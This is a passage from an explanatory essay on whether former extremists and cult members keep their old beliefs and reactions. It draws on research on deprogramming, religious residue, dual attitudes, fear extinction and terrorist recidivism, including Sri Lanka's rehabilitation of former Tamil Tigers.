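This kind of correlation can have several explanations. Martin and colleagues object that people who still think well of a group are unlikely to seek out its critics, and that the critics may help former members recognise harm that really occurred. People like Epstein, whom deprogramming failed to persuade, also often went back, so surveys of former members miss them. The deprogrammed people who do appear in the surveys would then look more hostile even if deprogramming had changed nobody's opinion. However, people taken out by force thought worse of the group than those who walked out, even though many had not been planning to leave and so might be expected to think better of it. This suggests that what they heard afterwards had some effect.

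The surveys by Solomon and Lewis also concerned people's opinions of their old groups, not whether a chant can bring back a trance. The British sociologist James Beckford interviewed former Unification Church members in the 1980s and found that most of those who had left without deprogramming also described something like floating. Many had nightmares, and confusion and listlessness often lasted six months or more. Beckford did not support deprogramming, and he rejected the idea that former members' accounts were all "atrocity tales". His interviews are the best reason to think that deprogrammers did not simply create the symptom, although the interviews cannot show how common it was.

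In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, Galanter (1983) followed up 66 people who had left the church. Twenty-three said they had had serious emotional problems after leaving, but after an average of 3.8 years the group seemed to have adjusted well. Most remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs, though those who had gone through deprogramming took a more negative view. Simi's interviewees, by contrast, had given up the belief but kept the reactions.

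Clinicians have continued to defend some form of intervention. In *Leaving the Cult / Recovery*, an extract from her 1995 book with Janja Lalich, Singer maintains that people who have had deprogramming or counselling return to normal life most easily. This is her impression as a therapist who mostly saw people who had accepted such help. Kent and Swanson accuse sociologists of refusing to use former members' testimony even when other sources confirmed it. In two court cases they examined, they found that most of what the former members said was credible, while current members often lied. Kent was involved in the dispute himself, as Lewis had written to the editors of a forthcoming volume in 1993, objecting that an article of Kent's relied on hostile former members.

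The sociologists' criticism also partly applies to the white supremacists. Simi and colleagues found some interviewees through partner organisations and took advice from Life After Hate, a group that helps people leave the far right. Such groups may have taught former members to describe their past as an addiction, but they are less likely to have taught them physical reactions such as Teddy's goose bumps.

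### Comparing leavers with people who never believed

Psychologists who study religion have compared former members with people who never belonged, a comparison missing from the research on extremists and cults. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people to test whether those who leave a religion come to resemble those who never had one. People who were never religious also give to charity, for example, so generosity in former believers could be a trace of their religion only if they give more than that group does.

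*People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes a first study of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 percent of whom said they had once been religious. Participants answered questions about their beliefs and practices, their attitudes to God, how helpful they thought they were, and whether they preferred everyone in a group to do well or to succeed on their own. In all three places, currently religious people scored highest on several of these measures, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. The differences may have been small, since a sample of this size can detect small ones.

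The second study tested behaviour as well as opinions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people from the same three places, with equal numbers in each group, and registered their plan in advance. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and could volunteer five to 15 minutes for another survey. Former believers donated less than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. Volunteering followed a different pattern. Among those who agreed to do the extra survey, current believers offered more time than either other group.

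Young points out that the participants answered questions about their religious identity before deciding what to give. The questions may have reminded current and former believers of religious teaching about generosity, and so raised their donations. Van Tongeren considers this unlikely because the participants also answered many other questions. Even if Young is right, a reminder that affects former believers more than people who were never religious would suggest that something of their religion remained.

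A middle position is also weaker evidence of residue than it appears. People who later give up their religion may have been less devout than others from the start, and so already in the middle. Their families may also have encouraged generosity for reasons unrelated to faith. A single survey cannot rule out either possibility, because it does not show what people were like before they left.

The third study followed 31,604 registered voters in New Zealand through annual surveys from 2009 to 2017. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among non-religious people. In any given year, participants were much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave religion and stop. This partly answers the objection, because the surveys tracked the same people before and after they left. But Young notes that being a volunteer can be part of anyone's identity,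 so people may keep volunteering out of habit, and religion may have little to do with it.

The same comparison would help with the white supremacists. Jackson's anger at his daughter may have come from beliefs he picked up in the movement, or from a prejudice he held before he joined and shared with neighbours who never did. Researchers cannot tell which without knowing how similar people who never joined react to such news.

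Former believers can also keep beliefs that they have reason to want to lose. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) compared the three groups again in a preregistered study of 925 people. Former believers were more inclined than never-religious people to believe in hell and the devil, and some did even though they no longer believed in God. Those who held such beliefs also tended to be more superstitious and to see patterns where there were none. Singer had also noticed a fear of damnation in former cult members. Some of their groups had warned that anyone who left would be damned along with their ancestors and children, and many who had left still half believed it.

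## How an old belief can survive a change of mind

Someone can reject a belief and still have the reactions that went with it, as Teddy does when a swastika gives him goose bumps. Laboratory research on attitudes and fear suggests how this could happen. A new attitude may override an old one that remains in memory, and an animal may learn that a signal has become safe without losing the earlier lesson that it was dangerous. The experiments involved students, other volunteers and laboratory animals, so applying the results to people who have left violent movements is an inference.

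### Overriding an attitude

In psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in 2000 that a new attitude may only override the old one, whereas most theories had assumed that it replaces it. The person is then left with dual attitudes. The old attitude comes to mind automatically, while the new one takes effort to retrieve. People who have time to think express the new attitude, but if they are distracted or rushed, they may fail to retrieve it and act on the old one. On this account, a former white supremacist could sincerely reject racism in an interview and still react with the old hostility in a sudden quarrel.

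Psychologists measure response speed to detect attitudes that people do not report. In evaluative priming, a picture appears just before a word, and the participant classifies the word as good or bad as quickly as possible. If a picture of a face speeds up responses to good words, the researchers infer that the face brings a good evaluation to mind. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) compares how quickly people sort items when different pairs of categories, such as a person's face and pleasant words, share a key.

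*Easier Done Than Undone* (Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, 2006) describes an early experiment by Petty and Jarvis that used priming. Participants first came to prefer one of two photographed men through conditioning, in which a picture repeatedly appears alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. They then learned that they shared more opinions with one man, Eddie, than with the other, Phil. This agreed with the conditioning for some participants and conflicted with it for others. Only the shared opinions affected how participants rated the two men, but the earlier conditioning still affected their responses in the priming task.

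In *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007) discuss four further experiments that Petty published with other colleagues in 2006. In one, the researchers conditioned participants to like or dislike a stranger, then gave them information about the stranger's opinions that either supported or contradicted this first impression. When the information contradicted it, participants' ratings followed the new information, but their automatic responses changed less and were closer to neutral, as if the old and new evaluations partly cancelled out.

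In another experiment, participants learned that the stranger was applying for a job at their university and read either a strong or a weak résumé. The résumé's quality had more influence on participants who had changed their minds about the stranger than on those who had not. Petty and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hidden conflict, because people who knowingly have mixed feelings about an issue also examine information about it more closely. In a third experiment, people who had changed their minds associated the stranger more strongly with doubt on an IAT, although they did not report more doubt.

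The priming result is the most direct evidence that the old evaluation survived. The résumé result could have a simpler explanation, since anyone who has just received contradictory information about a stranger has reason to read the next piece carefully.

If the old attitude survives, these results count against the strictest version of the dual attitudes theory, in which the two attitudes are stored in separate memory systems and operate in different situations. Attitudes that never came into contact would not conflict. Petty and colleagues propose that both attitudes are stored in one memory structure, with the old one tagged as wrong. The tag takes longer to retrieve than the old attitude, so a fast test may detect only the attitude.

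A person may also forget the tag marking a belief as wrong. In the sleeper effect, people dismiss a persuasive message because its source is unreliable, but the message influences them later. Petty and colleagues suggest that they no longer connect the message with their reason for rejecting it. Under the same model, someone like Darren, the truck driver who corrects his own hostile assumptions, might learn to think "wrong" faster with practice. Other research suggests that the stereotype might still come to mind.

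### What implicit measures can show

Psychologists disagree about what these fast tests measure. Some argue that people store only one evaluation of a thing, and that when they answer differently given more time, it is because they have thought further or want to seem unprejudiced. Others argue that people store no overall evaluation and form one from whatever comes to mind at the time. On that view, a fast response is no more likely than a slow one to reveal an attitude from years ago.

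Gregg and colleagues report that automatic attitudes also vary markedly from one measurement to the next. In one study they cite, people's usual automatic preference for flowers over insects weakened after they read a story in which flowers had become radioactive and insects nutritious. An association may not reflect anything the person once believed. For example, a former white supremacist's negative association with a minority could come from the surrounding culture rather than from the movement.

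However, the four experiments by Gregg and colleagues suggest that automatic preferences are harder to reverse than to create. Participants quickly came to prefer one of two imaginary social groups, both in what they reported and on the IAT. When the researchers then tried to reverse this, only the reported preference changed readily. Rydell et al. (2006) gave people differing amounts of information that contradicted an attitude. Reported attitudes changed after relatively little of it, while automatic attitudes changed slowly and steadily as it accumulated. An old attitude might therefore survive a change of mind only because it changes more slowly, and enough contrary experience could eventually replace it. Carter's nine years of unlearning hate would fit this pattern, but he described them from memory and nobody measured his attitudes during that time.

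### Extinction and the return of fear

Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the outcome that produced it stops. A rat that has repeatedly received a mild shock after a tone freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. Pavlov thought extinction did not destroy the original learning. *Modulation of Fear Extinction by Stress, Stress Hormones and Estradiol* (Stockhorst and Antov, 2016) describes the now standard view that the animal learns a second association, between the tone and the absence of a shock, which inhibits the fear.

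The main evidence for this view is that the fear can return without any further pairing of tone and shock. It can return when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction happened (renewal), after the animal receives a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or with time alone (spontaneous recovery). In one experiment, rats showed more fear the longer after extinction they were tested, up to 14 days.

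If shocks start to follow the tone again, the fear usually returns much faster than it first developed. This suggests that the old response was still stored.

### A worked example

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show how this could work using a revised version of a standard mathematical model of learning. Each cue, including the room, has a weight *w* that represents how strongly it predicts a shock. The animal's fear depends on the shock it expects, ŷ, which is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, or zero if that sum is negative. After each event, the weight of every cue present changes by

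λ(*y* − ŷ),

where *y* is 1 if a shock occurred and 0 if it did not, and λ is the learning rate. The animal therefore learns only when it is surprised.

Suppose a rat has learned to fear a tone in room A, and the tone's weight is now 1. The experimenter then plays the tone without a shock in room B, which is new to the rat and has a weight of 0. With λ = 0.3, a value the researchers use in many of their simulations, the weights change as follows.

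| Tones without a shock | Weight of tone | Weight of room B | Expected shock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Room B has become a safety signal. Once its weight cancels out the tone's remaining weight, the rat no longer expects a shock when it hears the tone there, so the missing shock doesn't surprise it and learning stops. The rat shows no fear in room B, but the tone still has half its original weight.

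All three kinds of return follow from these numbers. In renewal, the rat hears the tone in a new room C, where the safety signal is missing, so the expected shock is 0.50. In reinstatement, the rat receives one shock in room B without the tone, which raises the room's weight by 0.3 to −0.20. The next tone there produces an expected shock of 0.30.

Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by assuming that negative weights decay over time and positive weights do not. In their simulations, a negative weight loses 0.2 percent of its size at each time step. After 1,000 steps away from the experiment, room B's weight shrinks from −0.50 to about −0.07. The tone's weight is still 0.50, so the rat's expectation of a shock in room B, where it had stopped being afraid, is now about 0.43. A rat that had never learned to fear the tone would expect no shock in room C, or in room B after the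 long delay. But a single shock in room B would raise its expectation there from zero to 0.30, the same as the trained rat's. Reinstatement in this example is therefore not by itself evidence that the old fear survived.

An older experiment supports the assumption that safety learning fades before fear learning. Animals learned that some cues meant a shock and another meant safety. After 35 days, they were as afraid of a danger cue as they had been after one day, but the safety cue reduced their fear less. This resembles the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget why they rejected it.

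The exact numbers have no special meaning, because Paskewitz and colleagues chose their settings by hand and tried to reproduce only which group of animals would show more fear, not how much more. Their model also cannot explain why, when fear of two cues is extinguished in the same room at different times, the fear extinguished first recovers more. A rival theory is that the animal treats the periods with and without shocks as different situations, and its fear returns when it infers that the dangerous situation is back. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 studies and still describes the mechanism of spontaneous recovery as less clear than those behind other forms of relapse.

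### How the effect of stress depends on its timing

Stress makes the body release hormones that affect memory, including cortisol. In *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction*, De Quervain, Wolf and Roozendaal (2019) conclude that such hormones help the brain store what it has just learned but temporarily make it harder to retrieve what it learned earlier. Stress soon after new learning should therefore strengthen the memory of it, while stress just before a test may make that memory harder to recall.

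*Stress enhances the consolidation of extinction memory in a predictive learning task* (Hamacher-Dang, Engler and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the effect of stress after learning. The 46 participants played the doctor of an imaginary patient and predicted which foods would upset his stomach. On the first day, certain foods made him ill in restaurant A. On the second day, the same foods did him no harm in restaurant B. Immediately afterwards, 22 participants held a hand in ice-cold water for three minutes while an experimenter watched and filmed them. The other 24 used warm water, and nobody watched.

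On the third day, the stressed group predicted illness less often than the control group in restaurant B, so they had retained the new learning better. In restaurant A, the groups did not differ, and both predicted illness more often than in B. Stress seemed to strengthen the new learning only where people had acquired it, although the statistical test for a difference between the restaurants fell just short of significance. In *Cortisol administration after extinction in a fear-conditioning paradigm with traumatic film clips*, Brueckner, Lass-Hennemann and colleagues (2019) gave 50 healthy volunteers cortisol or a placebo immediately after extinction, and found that cortisol prevented the return of fear.

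Other evidence conflicts with this simple rule. The review *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* concludes that stress after extinction causes fear to return. The amount of stress may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention*, low doses of stress hormones strengthen memory storage, while high doses impair it.

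Stress just before a test can make either the old or the new memory harder to retrieve. *Could Stress Contribute to Pain-Related Fear in Chronic Pain?* describes experiments in which stress impaired retrieval of the new learning in a prediction task, but impaired retrieval of the original fear in a fear-conditioning task. The researchers suggest that stress has more effect on the more emotional memory.

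This complicates any explanation of relapse in former extremists. If Bonnie's old hatred was more emotional than her newer tolerance, these experiments suggest that stress should have made the hatred harder to retrieve. The dual attitudes model predicts that it should have become easier to retrieve if her anger left her less able to think. No experiment has tested either prediction on someone like her.

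Stress can also have effects long after it has passed. In *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* (Klinke, Lange and Andreatta, 2025), half of 131 healthy men took a stressful ice-water test. A day later, all the men learned that one coloured shape often came before an electric shock and another never did. The next day they went through extinction, seeing the shapes again without shocks. Among those tested 15 days after extinction, the stressed men startled more at the shape that had signalled a shock than at the safe one. Stress had no such effect on what the men said about the shapes, so a physical reaction can return without a matching change in what people report.

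### When the old response may really be gone

Training can weaken the old association more thoroughly than in the example above. Suppose the rat, after extinction in room B, hears the tone without a shock in a new room C until it stops being afraid there too. The tone's association with the shock starts at 0.50, with no safety signal to cancel it, and falls to 0.25. After the same training in a fourth room, it falls to about 0.13, leaving much less fear to return elsewhere. Paskewitz and colleagues report that extinction in several places reduces renewal in animals, and that people with a fear of spiders benefit from exposure in several places. Overlay and replacement may therefore both happen, to varying degrees, during the same training.

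The strongest evidence for complete erasure comes from infant rats. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (Jovanovic, Nylocks and Gamwell, 2013) describes experiments in which extinguished fear did not return in rats about 16 days old, either in a new place or after a shock without the cue, but did return in rats about a week older. Extinction in the older rats involves the prefrontal cortex, a late-maturing region that inhibits fear, while in the infants it relies only on the amygdala, where the brain stores the fear memory.

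Another possible explanation comes from the model. Very young rats do not seem to learn to fear a place. If the room has no weight in the model, learning changes only the cue's weight, which drops to zero. Either way, the finding may not apply to adults, who can tell one place from another.

Researchers have also tried to erase fear in adults by having them recall the fear memory first. Stockhorst and Antov explain that recalling a memory appears to make it unstable for up to an hour, during which a drug or extinction training might alter it permanently. Extinction training during this period prevented the return of fear in some human studies but not in others. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* describes an experiment in which rats that went through this procedure showed no trace of extinction about three hours later.

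Even a fear that stays away in a new room might still come back after a shock or a longer delay.

### From laboratory fear to an ideology

A rat that fears a tone has learned that one signal predicts one outcome. An ideology contains many claims, and believers can defend them with arguments or reinterpret evidence against them, as David did when he decided that the soldiers he admired must be partly white. Treating an ideology as one large conditioned response leaves out this reasoning. The conditioning model better fits reactions such as Teddy's goose bumps, but even there it requires guessing what the swastika once predicted, perhaps excitement or belonging.

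The attitude experiments also involved attitudes much simpler than an ideology. If a former extremist responded quickly and positively to a symbol, that would show only that a good evaluation had come to mind, not that the person still believed in a racial hierarchy. The experiments created impressions of strangers in a laboratory, and an attitude built up over years among friends may not survive in the same way. It might be stronger after so much repetition, but it might also change over years of living differently.

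Extinction also requires repeated exposure to the signal without its old outcome. Many people who leave a movement avoid its music, symbols and members. If the conditioning model applies to them, their reactions may persist partly because extinction never took place. However, Melanie believes that listening to white-power music again would restore her old mindset. If the music still gave her the same pleasure, playing it would strengthen the old response.

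Renewal suggests that a former prisoner who was calm in a rehabilitation programme might react differently at home. But going home changes far more than moving a rat to another room in an experiment, because the person may also meet old comrades, lose a counsellor's support or face new threats.

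## Whether retained belief leads people back to violence

Former militants who keep their radical beliefs are more likely to return to terrorism than those who lose them, according to *Returning to the Fight*, a study of 87 autobiographies. However, courts seldom convict the same person of terrorism twice. Both findings can be true, because the risk of returning can be several times higher for people who keep their beliefs and still be small.

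### Two sets of figures

Many militants in the autobiographies returned to terrorism. Altier and Boyle report in their article on the London Bridge attacker that 82 periods of involvement ended in prison, and that the militant returned to terrorism after 64 percent of them. Militants also returned after 58 percent of voluntary exits. About two-thirds of the twelve militants who stopped because their group was defeated became involved again. Ordinary criminals reoffend at similar rates.

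*Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) used the country's central criminal record to follow 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Seventy-six of them (18.7 percent) were convicted of a later offence, and more than half of the first new offences were traffic violations. Only ten people (2.5 percent) were convicted of terrorism again.

*The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) tracked people convicted of terrorism-related offences in the United States since September 2001. Of the 354 who had returned to the community, 11 (3.1 percent) had reoffended by June 2020. This rate is close to the Belgian figure for terrorism, but it counts any offence, including forgery, minor theft and driving without a licence while on parole. Only one of the 11 had even a possible link to extremism. He had smuggled people for profit, including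 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and he went back to smuggling.

Most of the other official figures in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Silke and Morrison, 2020) are also low. Two sources give higher figures: an Israeli study discussed in that paper, and *Risk and Rehabilitation*, a study of how US probation officers work with extremist offenders.

| Group | What counted as a return | Share | Source |
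|---|---|---:|---|
| Autobiographies, exits through prison | Return to terrorism | 64% | Altier and Boyle |
| Autobiographies, voluntary exits | Return to terrorism | 58% | Altier and Boyle |
| Belgium, 407 convicted | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% | Vande Velde and Mine |
| Belgium, the same 407 | Any new conviction | 18.7% | Vande Velde and Mine |
| United States, 354 released | Any new offence | 3.1% | Hodwitz |
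| United States, extremists in federal courts | Any new offence | 13.1% | *Risk and Rehabilitation* |
| United States, extremists in state and local cases | Any new offence | 26.4% | *Risk and Rehabilitation* |
| England and Wales, 196 released | New terrorism conviction | 3% | Silke and Morrison |
| Northern Ireland, 453 released | Recall to prison over alleged terrorism | 2.2% | Silke and Morrison |
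| Netherlands, 189 on probation | Any new offence | 5.8% | Silke and Morrison |
| Guantanamo Bay, 714 released | Confirmed return to violent extremism | 16.9% | Silke and Morrison |
| Israel, 1,517 security prisoners | Recidivism within five years | 60.2% | Silke and Morrison |

The Israeli figure probably covers a different kind of prisoner. These prisoners had served only 32 weeks on average. Some had spent less than a week in prison, and some had not been convicted when they were released. Silke and Morrison suspect that many were rioters or street protesters.

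The high American figures are harder to dismiss. *Risk and Rehabilitation* includes many domestic extremists, who reoffended at a rate of 19.8 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for people linked to international jihadism. Opponents of abortion had the highest rate, at 44.2 percent. Of all those who reoffended, 72 percent committed at least one new extremist crime. Hodwitz's sample leaned towards people tied to groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so its low rate may not hold for other kinds of American extremist.

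### Why the autobiographies and the records disagree

Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 87 authors had 185 periods of involvement between them. Every period after an author's first must have been a return, which makes 98 returns, or more than half of all periods.

The rates of 64 and 58 percent are shares of exits rather than of people, so people who leave repeatedly count more than once. If one man leaves a group once and stays out, and another leaves four times and goes back after each of the first three, they have five exits and three returns between them. That is a rate of 60 percent, although only one of them ever went back and neither is now active. Many of these exits would also leave no trace in a criminal record, because a member who quits in anger and rejoins a year later may never go to court.

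The people studied also differ. A life of repeated arrests and escapes may make a better book than a short involvement followed by a quiet job. The Belgian sample, by contrast, includes people convicted only of giving a group material support. Most of the authors also had no rehabilitation programme and no parole officer watching them closely.

The length of follow-up also matters. An autobiography may cover decades, while many of the Belgians had been convicted only a few years before the count ended. An earlier Belgian count, ending in 2020, found rates of 1.1 percent for terrorism and 9.9 percent for any offence. The later rates are higher partly because more time had passed. Among the 286 people in both counts, the second found 32 new reoffenders. Vande Velde and Mine also left out 208 people convicted in their absence, because they may have died or moved abroad without the authorities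 knowing. This makes the sample more reliable but also removes anyone who was still fighting in another country.

Even the newer count is probably too low. None of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded new offence, which the researchers attribute to delays in courts and record-keeping. The follow-up period also starts at conviction, so it includes time in prison, when people have little chance to reoffend. This may explain why group leaders, who get longer sentences, appeared less likely to reoffend than people who had only given material help.

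Surveillance lowers recorded reoffending by discouraging it, but also raises it by catching more of the people who reoffend. In Britain, police, prison and probation staff jointly manage released terrorist prisoners. They can impose electronic tags and curfews, limit internet use and forbid meetings with certain people, and anyone who breaks the conditions may go back to prison. Silke and Morrison doubt that this supervision alone explains why so few terrorist prisoners reoffend, because 13 percent of serious sex offenders under the same system reoffended within a year of release, compared with 3 percent of terrorist prisoners over a much longer period.

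Hodwitz doubts that many American offenders return to crime unnoticed, because the authorities caught some of them for things as small as using a computer. But one man in the study had been abusing his partner since before his terrorism case, and the abuse entered the record only when she reported him, 16 years after his release.

Undetected activity cannot explain the whole gap, however. If 58 percent of the Belgians had gone back to terrorism, a recorded rate of 2.5 percent would mean that the authorities had failed to detect or prosecute about 96 percent of those cases, which is hard to believe of a group watched so closely. If they had missed half the cases, the true rate would be 5 percent.

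Reconviction figures also leave out people who reoffend but die before trial. Usman Khan left prison in December 2018 after serving eight years for planning terrorist attacks. In November 2019 he killed two people near London Bridge, and police shot him dead. The official figure of six reconvictions among 196 released prisoners therefore does not include him. Adding him raises the rate from 3 to 3.6 percent.

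A similar case was in Berlin in July 2026, when a van drove into a crowd near the city's Pride festival. Dazio and Moulson (2026), in *Questions mount after deadly Berlin Pride attack. Here's what to know*, report that one woman died and 29 people were injured. The suspect, 21-year-old Abdul Ballout, had a previous conviction linked to his ties to Islamic State. He died after a search of nearly 24 hours, so he too will not be counted in reconviction figures.

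Estimates of how many released Guantanamo detainees returned to violent extremism vary widely with the standard of proof. US intelligence confirmed that 16.9 percent had done so and suspected another 12.2 percent, in some cases on the word of a single source. An independent review in 2014 used stricter criteria and found 8.4 percent for confirmed and suspected cases combined.

### What a low rate says about belief

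A low rate of return to terrorism does not show that people changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and half of them still believe in violence. If 4 percent of the believers and 1 percent of the others return to terrorism, that is 20 people from the first group and 5 from the second, an overall rate of 2.5 percent. The rate would be the same if 25 people returned and all 1,000 still believed in violence, or if 25 returned and none still believed in it.

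In the first case, belief makes a person four times as likely to return, and believers account for 20 of the 25 returns. But 480 of the 500 believers do not return. A programme that brought every believer down to the lower risk would have to change 500 people's minds to prevent 15 returns. These numbers could be used to argue for such a programme as a way to prevent attacks, or against it as too much state interference.

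The reasons Silke and Morrison give for the low rates would also apply to people who still believe. One is that terrorists mostly see violence as a means to a political end. Someone with that view may, much like Magee, stop when the political situation changes without deciding that the violence was wrong. Another is that terrorists tend to be more mentally stable than other violent offenders. A study of killers in Northern Ireland in the 1980s found mental illness in 16 percent of political killers and 58 percent of the others, even though the authorities sent political killers for assessment only if they behaved very strangely in custody.

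To learn whether belief matters, researchers have to compare people who hold radical beliefs with people who don't. *Returning to the Fight* did this and found that radical beliefs and connections to people still involved in terrorism both made a return more likely. Once the researchers accounted for these, marriage, children and jobs did not generally make a return less likely, at least in the short term. Vande Velde and Mine report that other studies have also linked strong radical beliefs and continuing ties to a higher risk. They cannot test this with their own data, because criminal records contain nothing about belief and ten cases are too few to analyse.

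In the autobiographies, a writer who went back to violence has a reason to say he had believed in the cause all along, since otherwise his return would look foolish or weak. That would make belief seem a better predictor of return than it was. Belief is also hard to separate from friendship, because people who still believe are more likely to stay in touch with old comrades, who help sustain their belief.

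In one case, ties and circumstances drew someone back after he had stopped believing. Speckhard and Ellenberg, in *The Disengagement and Deradicalization Debate*, describe a boy they call Ibn Omar, who was 14 and preparing to become a suicide bomber for Islamic State when his parents persuaded him to escape to Turkey. He kept believing in the group for about seven months, then stopped. Some months after his interview, Islamic State operatives in Turkey contacted him and convinced him to help free his home from Kurdish forces. A land mine killed him on the way back into Syria. He may have stopped believing in Islamic State but kept a grievance that the group could use to draw him back.

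Others keep the belief for years with no reported return to the group. TM, who had led a German branch of the Ku Klux Klan, left in 2002 after intelligence officers warned him that he would go to prison if his followers committed violence. He was still proud of his "little Aryans", as he called his children, and did not fully reckon with his past until 2012. A dinner with his Turkish landlord's family shook him. He had gone hoping to expose the man as a terrorist, and the family served him his favourite meal, chicken and fries.

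### Whether belief is the state's business

Those who think disengagement is enough can argue on principle that a government may prevent and punish violence, but citizens of a free country are entitled to their opinions, including the opinion that a past bombing was justified. If McCauley is right that very few people with extreme ideas act on them, a state that treated the ideas as dangerous would police many harmless people.

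Officials can check whether a former prisoner is meeting old comrades or buying chemicals, but they cannot directly check what he believes. A prisoner who knows that earlier release depends on a change of heart has a reason to report one, even if it has not happened. Linda Epstein signed a renunciation of the Hare Krishna movement and later disowned it, which shows that such statements can be unreliable.

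Northern Ireland is the best example for the view that retained belief need not lead people back to violence. Its early-release scheme required no change of belief, and of the 453 prisoners released under it, the authorities had recalled only ten over alleged terrorism by 2011. Silke and Morrison say disengagement is arguably a more useful measure than deradicalisation. Hodwitz adds that strict supervision of people who commit mostly minor offences, if any, restricts their freedom and wastes money.

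People who worry that retained belief leads back to violence can accept all of these figures. Northern Ireland's prisoners came home to a peace settlement, so their beliefs gave them little reason to fight. The low rate is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the settlement collapsed. Staying out of trouble while wearing an electronic tag is limited evidence for the same reason, because supervision usually ends at some point and the belief may outlast it.

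Khan's case supports this worry. Some people had considered him a model of rehabilitation, and he was taking part in a government disengagement programme and wearing a GPS tag. Altier and Boyle think he was probably still deeply committed to his ideology. After his release he remained preoccupied with Kashmir, where his family came from and where he had once hoped to set up a training camp. But he was also young, had been a leader in his cell, and had been disowned by his family and friends after his first conviction. These are all risk factors in Altier and Boyle's research, so belief alone does not explain his return to violence.

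A single return to violence can also do enormous harm, which the percentage of people who return does not show. After the Berlin attack, The Irish Times' *Why was Berlin's Pride attacker still free to strike?* (2026) reported growing scrutiny of the courts, the police and deradicalisation efforts. An official deciding whether to release someone may care more about the worst case than the average.

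Speckhard and Ellenberg interviewed 261 jihadists and 51 white supremacists and concluded that rehabilitation has to address both belief and behaviour. People who still believe may return to the group or support it from a distance. Others may stay after they stop believing, as 12 of the white supremacists did because they feared losing their closest friends and even relatives. The researchers did not set out to compare how often believers and non-believers return, so the interviews do not show how much extra risk a retained belief carries.

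As a compromise, CREST recommends that every programme include some work on beliefs, offered when it suits the person and alongside help with friendships, identity, personal needs and mental health. This fits the evidence better than requiring prisoners to renounce their beliefs before release. Keeping those beliefs does seem to raise the risk of returning to violence, but officials cannot reliably confirm that someone has given them up, and the requirement would reward people for pretending.

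### The rehabilitation of the Tamil Tigers

The compromise assumes that programmes can change beliefs. The largest test of this comes from Sri Lanka, where the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers) fought for a separate state from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then put about 12,000 people through rehabilitation centres.

David Webber and colleagues compared 490 former Tigers who went through the full programme with 111 who received only a minimal version. The full programme offered psychological counselling, classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and mentoring by successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. The researchers thought that people join violent movements partly to feel that their lives matter, and that a programme should therefore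 offer them another way to feel it.

Participants filled in questionnaires at the beginning and end of the year. Five questions measured support for violent extremism, and 11 measured shame, humiliation and feelings of insignificance. Support for extremism fell over the year among those in the full programme, and fell further than among those in the minimal one. Participants who had kept in touch with other former fighters expressed more extreme views, as the autobiographies would suggest.

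A second study compared 179 former Tiger fighters with 144 similar Tamils who had not taken part in the uprising. The former fighters were significantly less extreme. By contrast, the former religious believers whom Van Tongeren and colleagues studied seemed to keep part of their old outlook. If the fighters' answers were honest, the programme had done more than suppress an old belief.

There are strong reasons to doubt that all the participants answered honestly. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program* points out that they were detainees without lawyers or clear criteria for release, and that staff from the centres were present while the researchers collected their answers. United Nations investigators identified eight of the centres as places where torture and sexual violence occurred. A detainee in such a place might well deny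 supporting the Tigers, whatever he thought. People in the full programme may also have learned better than the others what the staff wanted to hear.

The pressure continued after release. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced visits at home. Their Tamil neighbours who had never been detained had less to fear from giving an extreme answer, and this difference alone could make the former fighters look more moderate.

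The article also questions whether the detainees had been extremists. Officials had told people in the internment camps to surrender if they had spent even a day with the Tigers, and many who surrendered had been forced to join. By the government's count, only 1,351 had been leaders or had been extensively involved in operations or attacks. A forced recruit may have been less committed to the cause than a civilian who chose to support it, which could also explain the result of the comparison with the community. Ilankai Tamil Sangam is a Tamil organisation with a clear side in this dispute, and the article attacks the researchers' ethics as well as their methods. It says that one of them had led the programme and another had advised it, though the paper called the research team unaffiliated with the government. Even so, the presence of staff would be a problem in any survey of prisoners.

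None of these objections explains why support for extremism fell during the year, unless the pressure to give the right answer grew, so the change could be partly real. But it took place after the Tigers had lost their army, leaders and territory, and people may give up on a cause because it has become hopeless. In that case the minimal group should have changed too, though perhaps more slowly. Webber and colleagues warn that participants who kept their old connections could radicalise again if the demand for a separate state revived.

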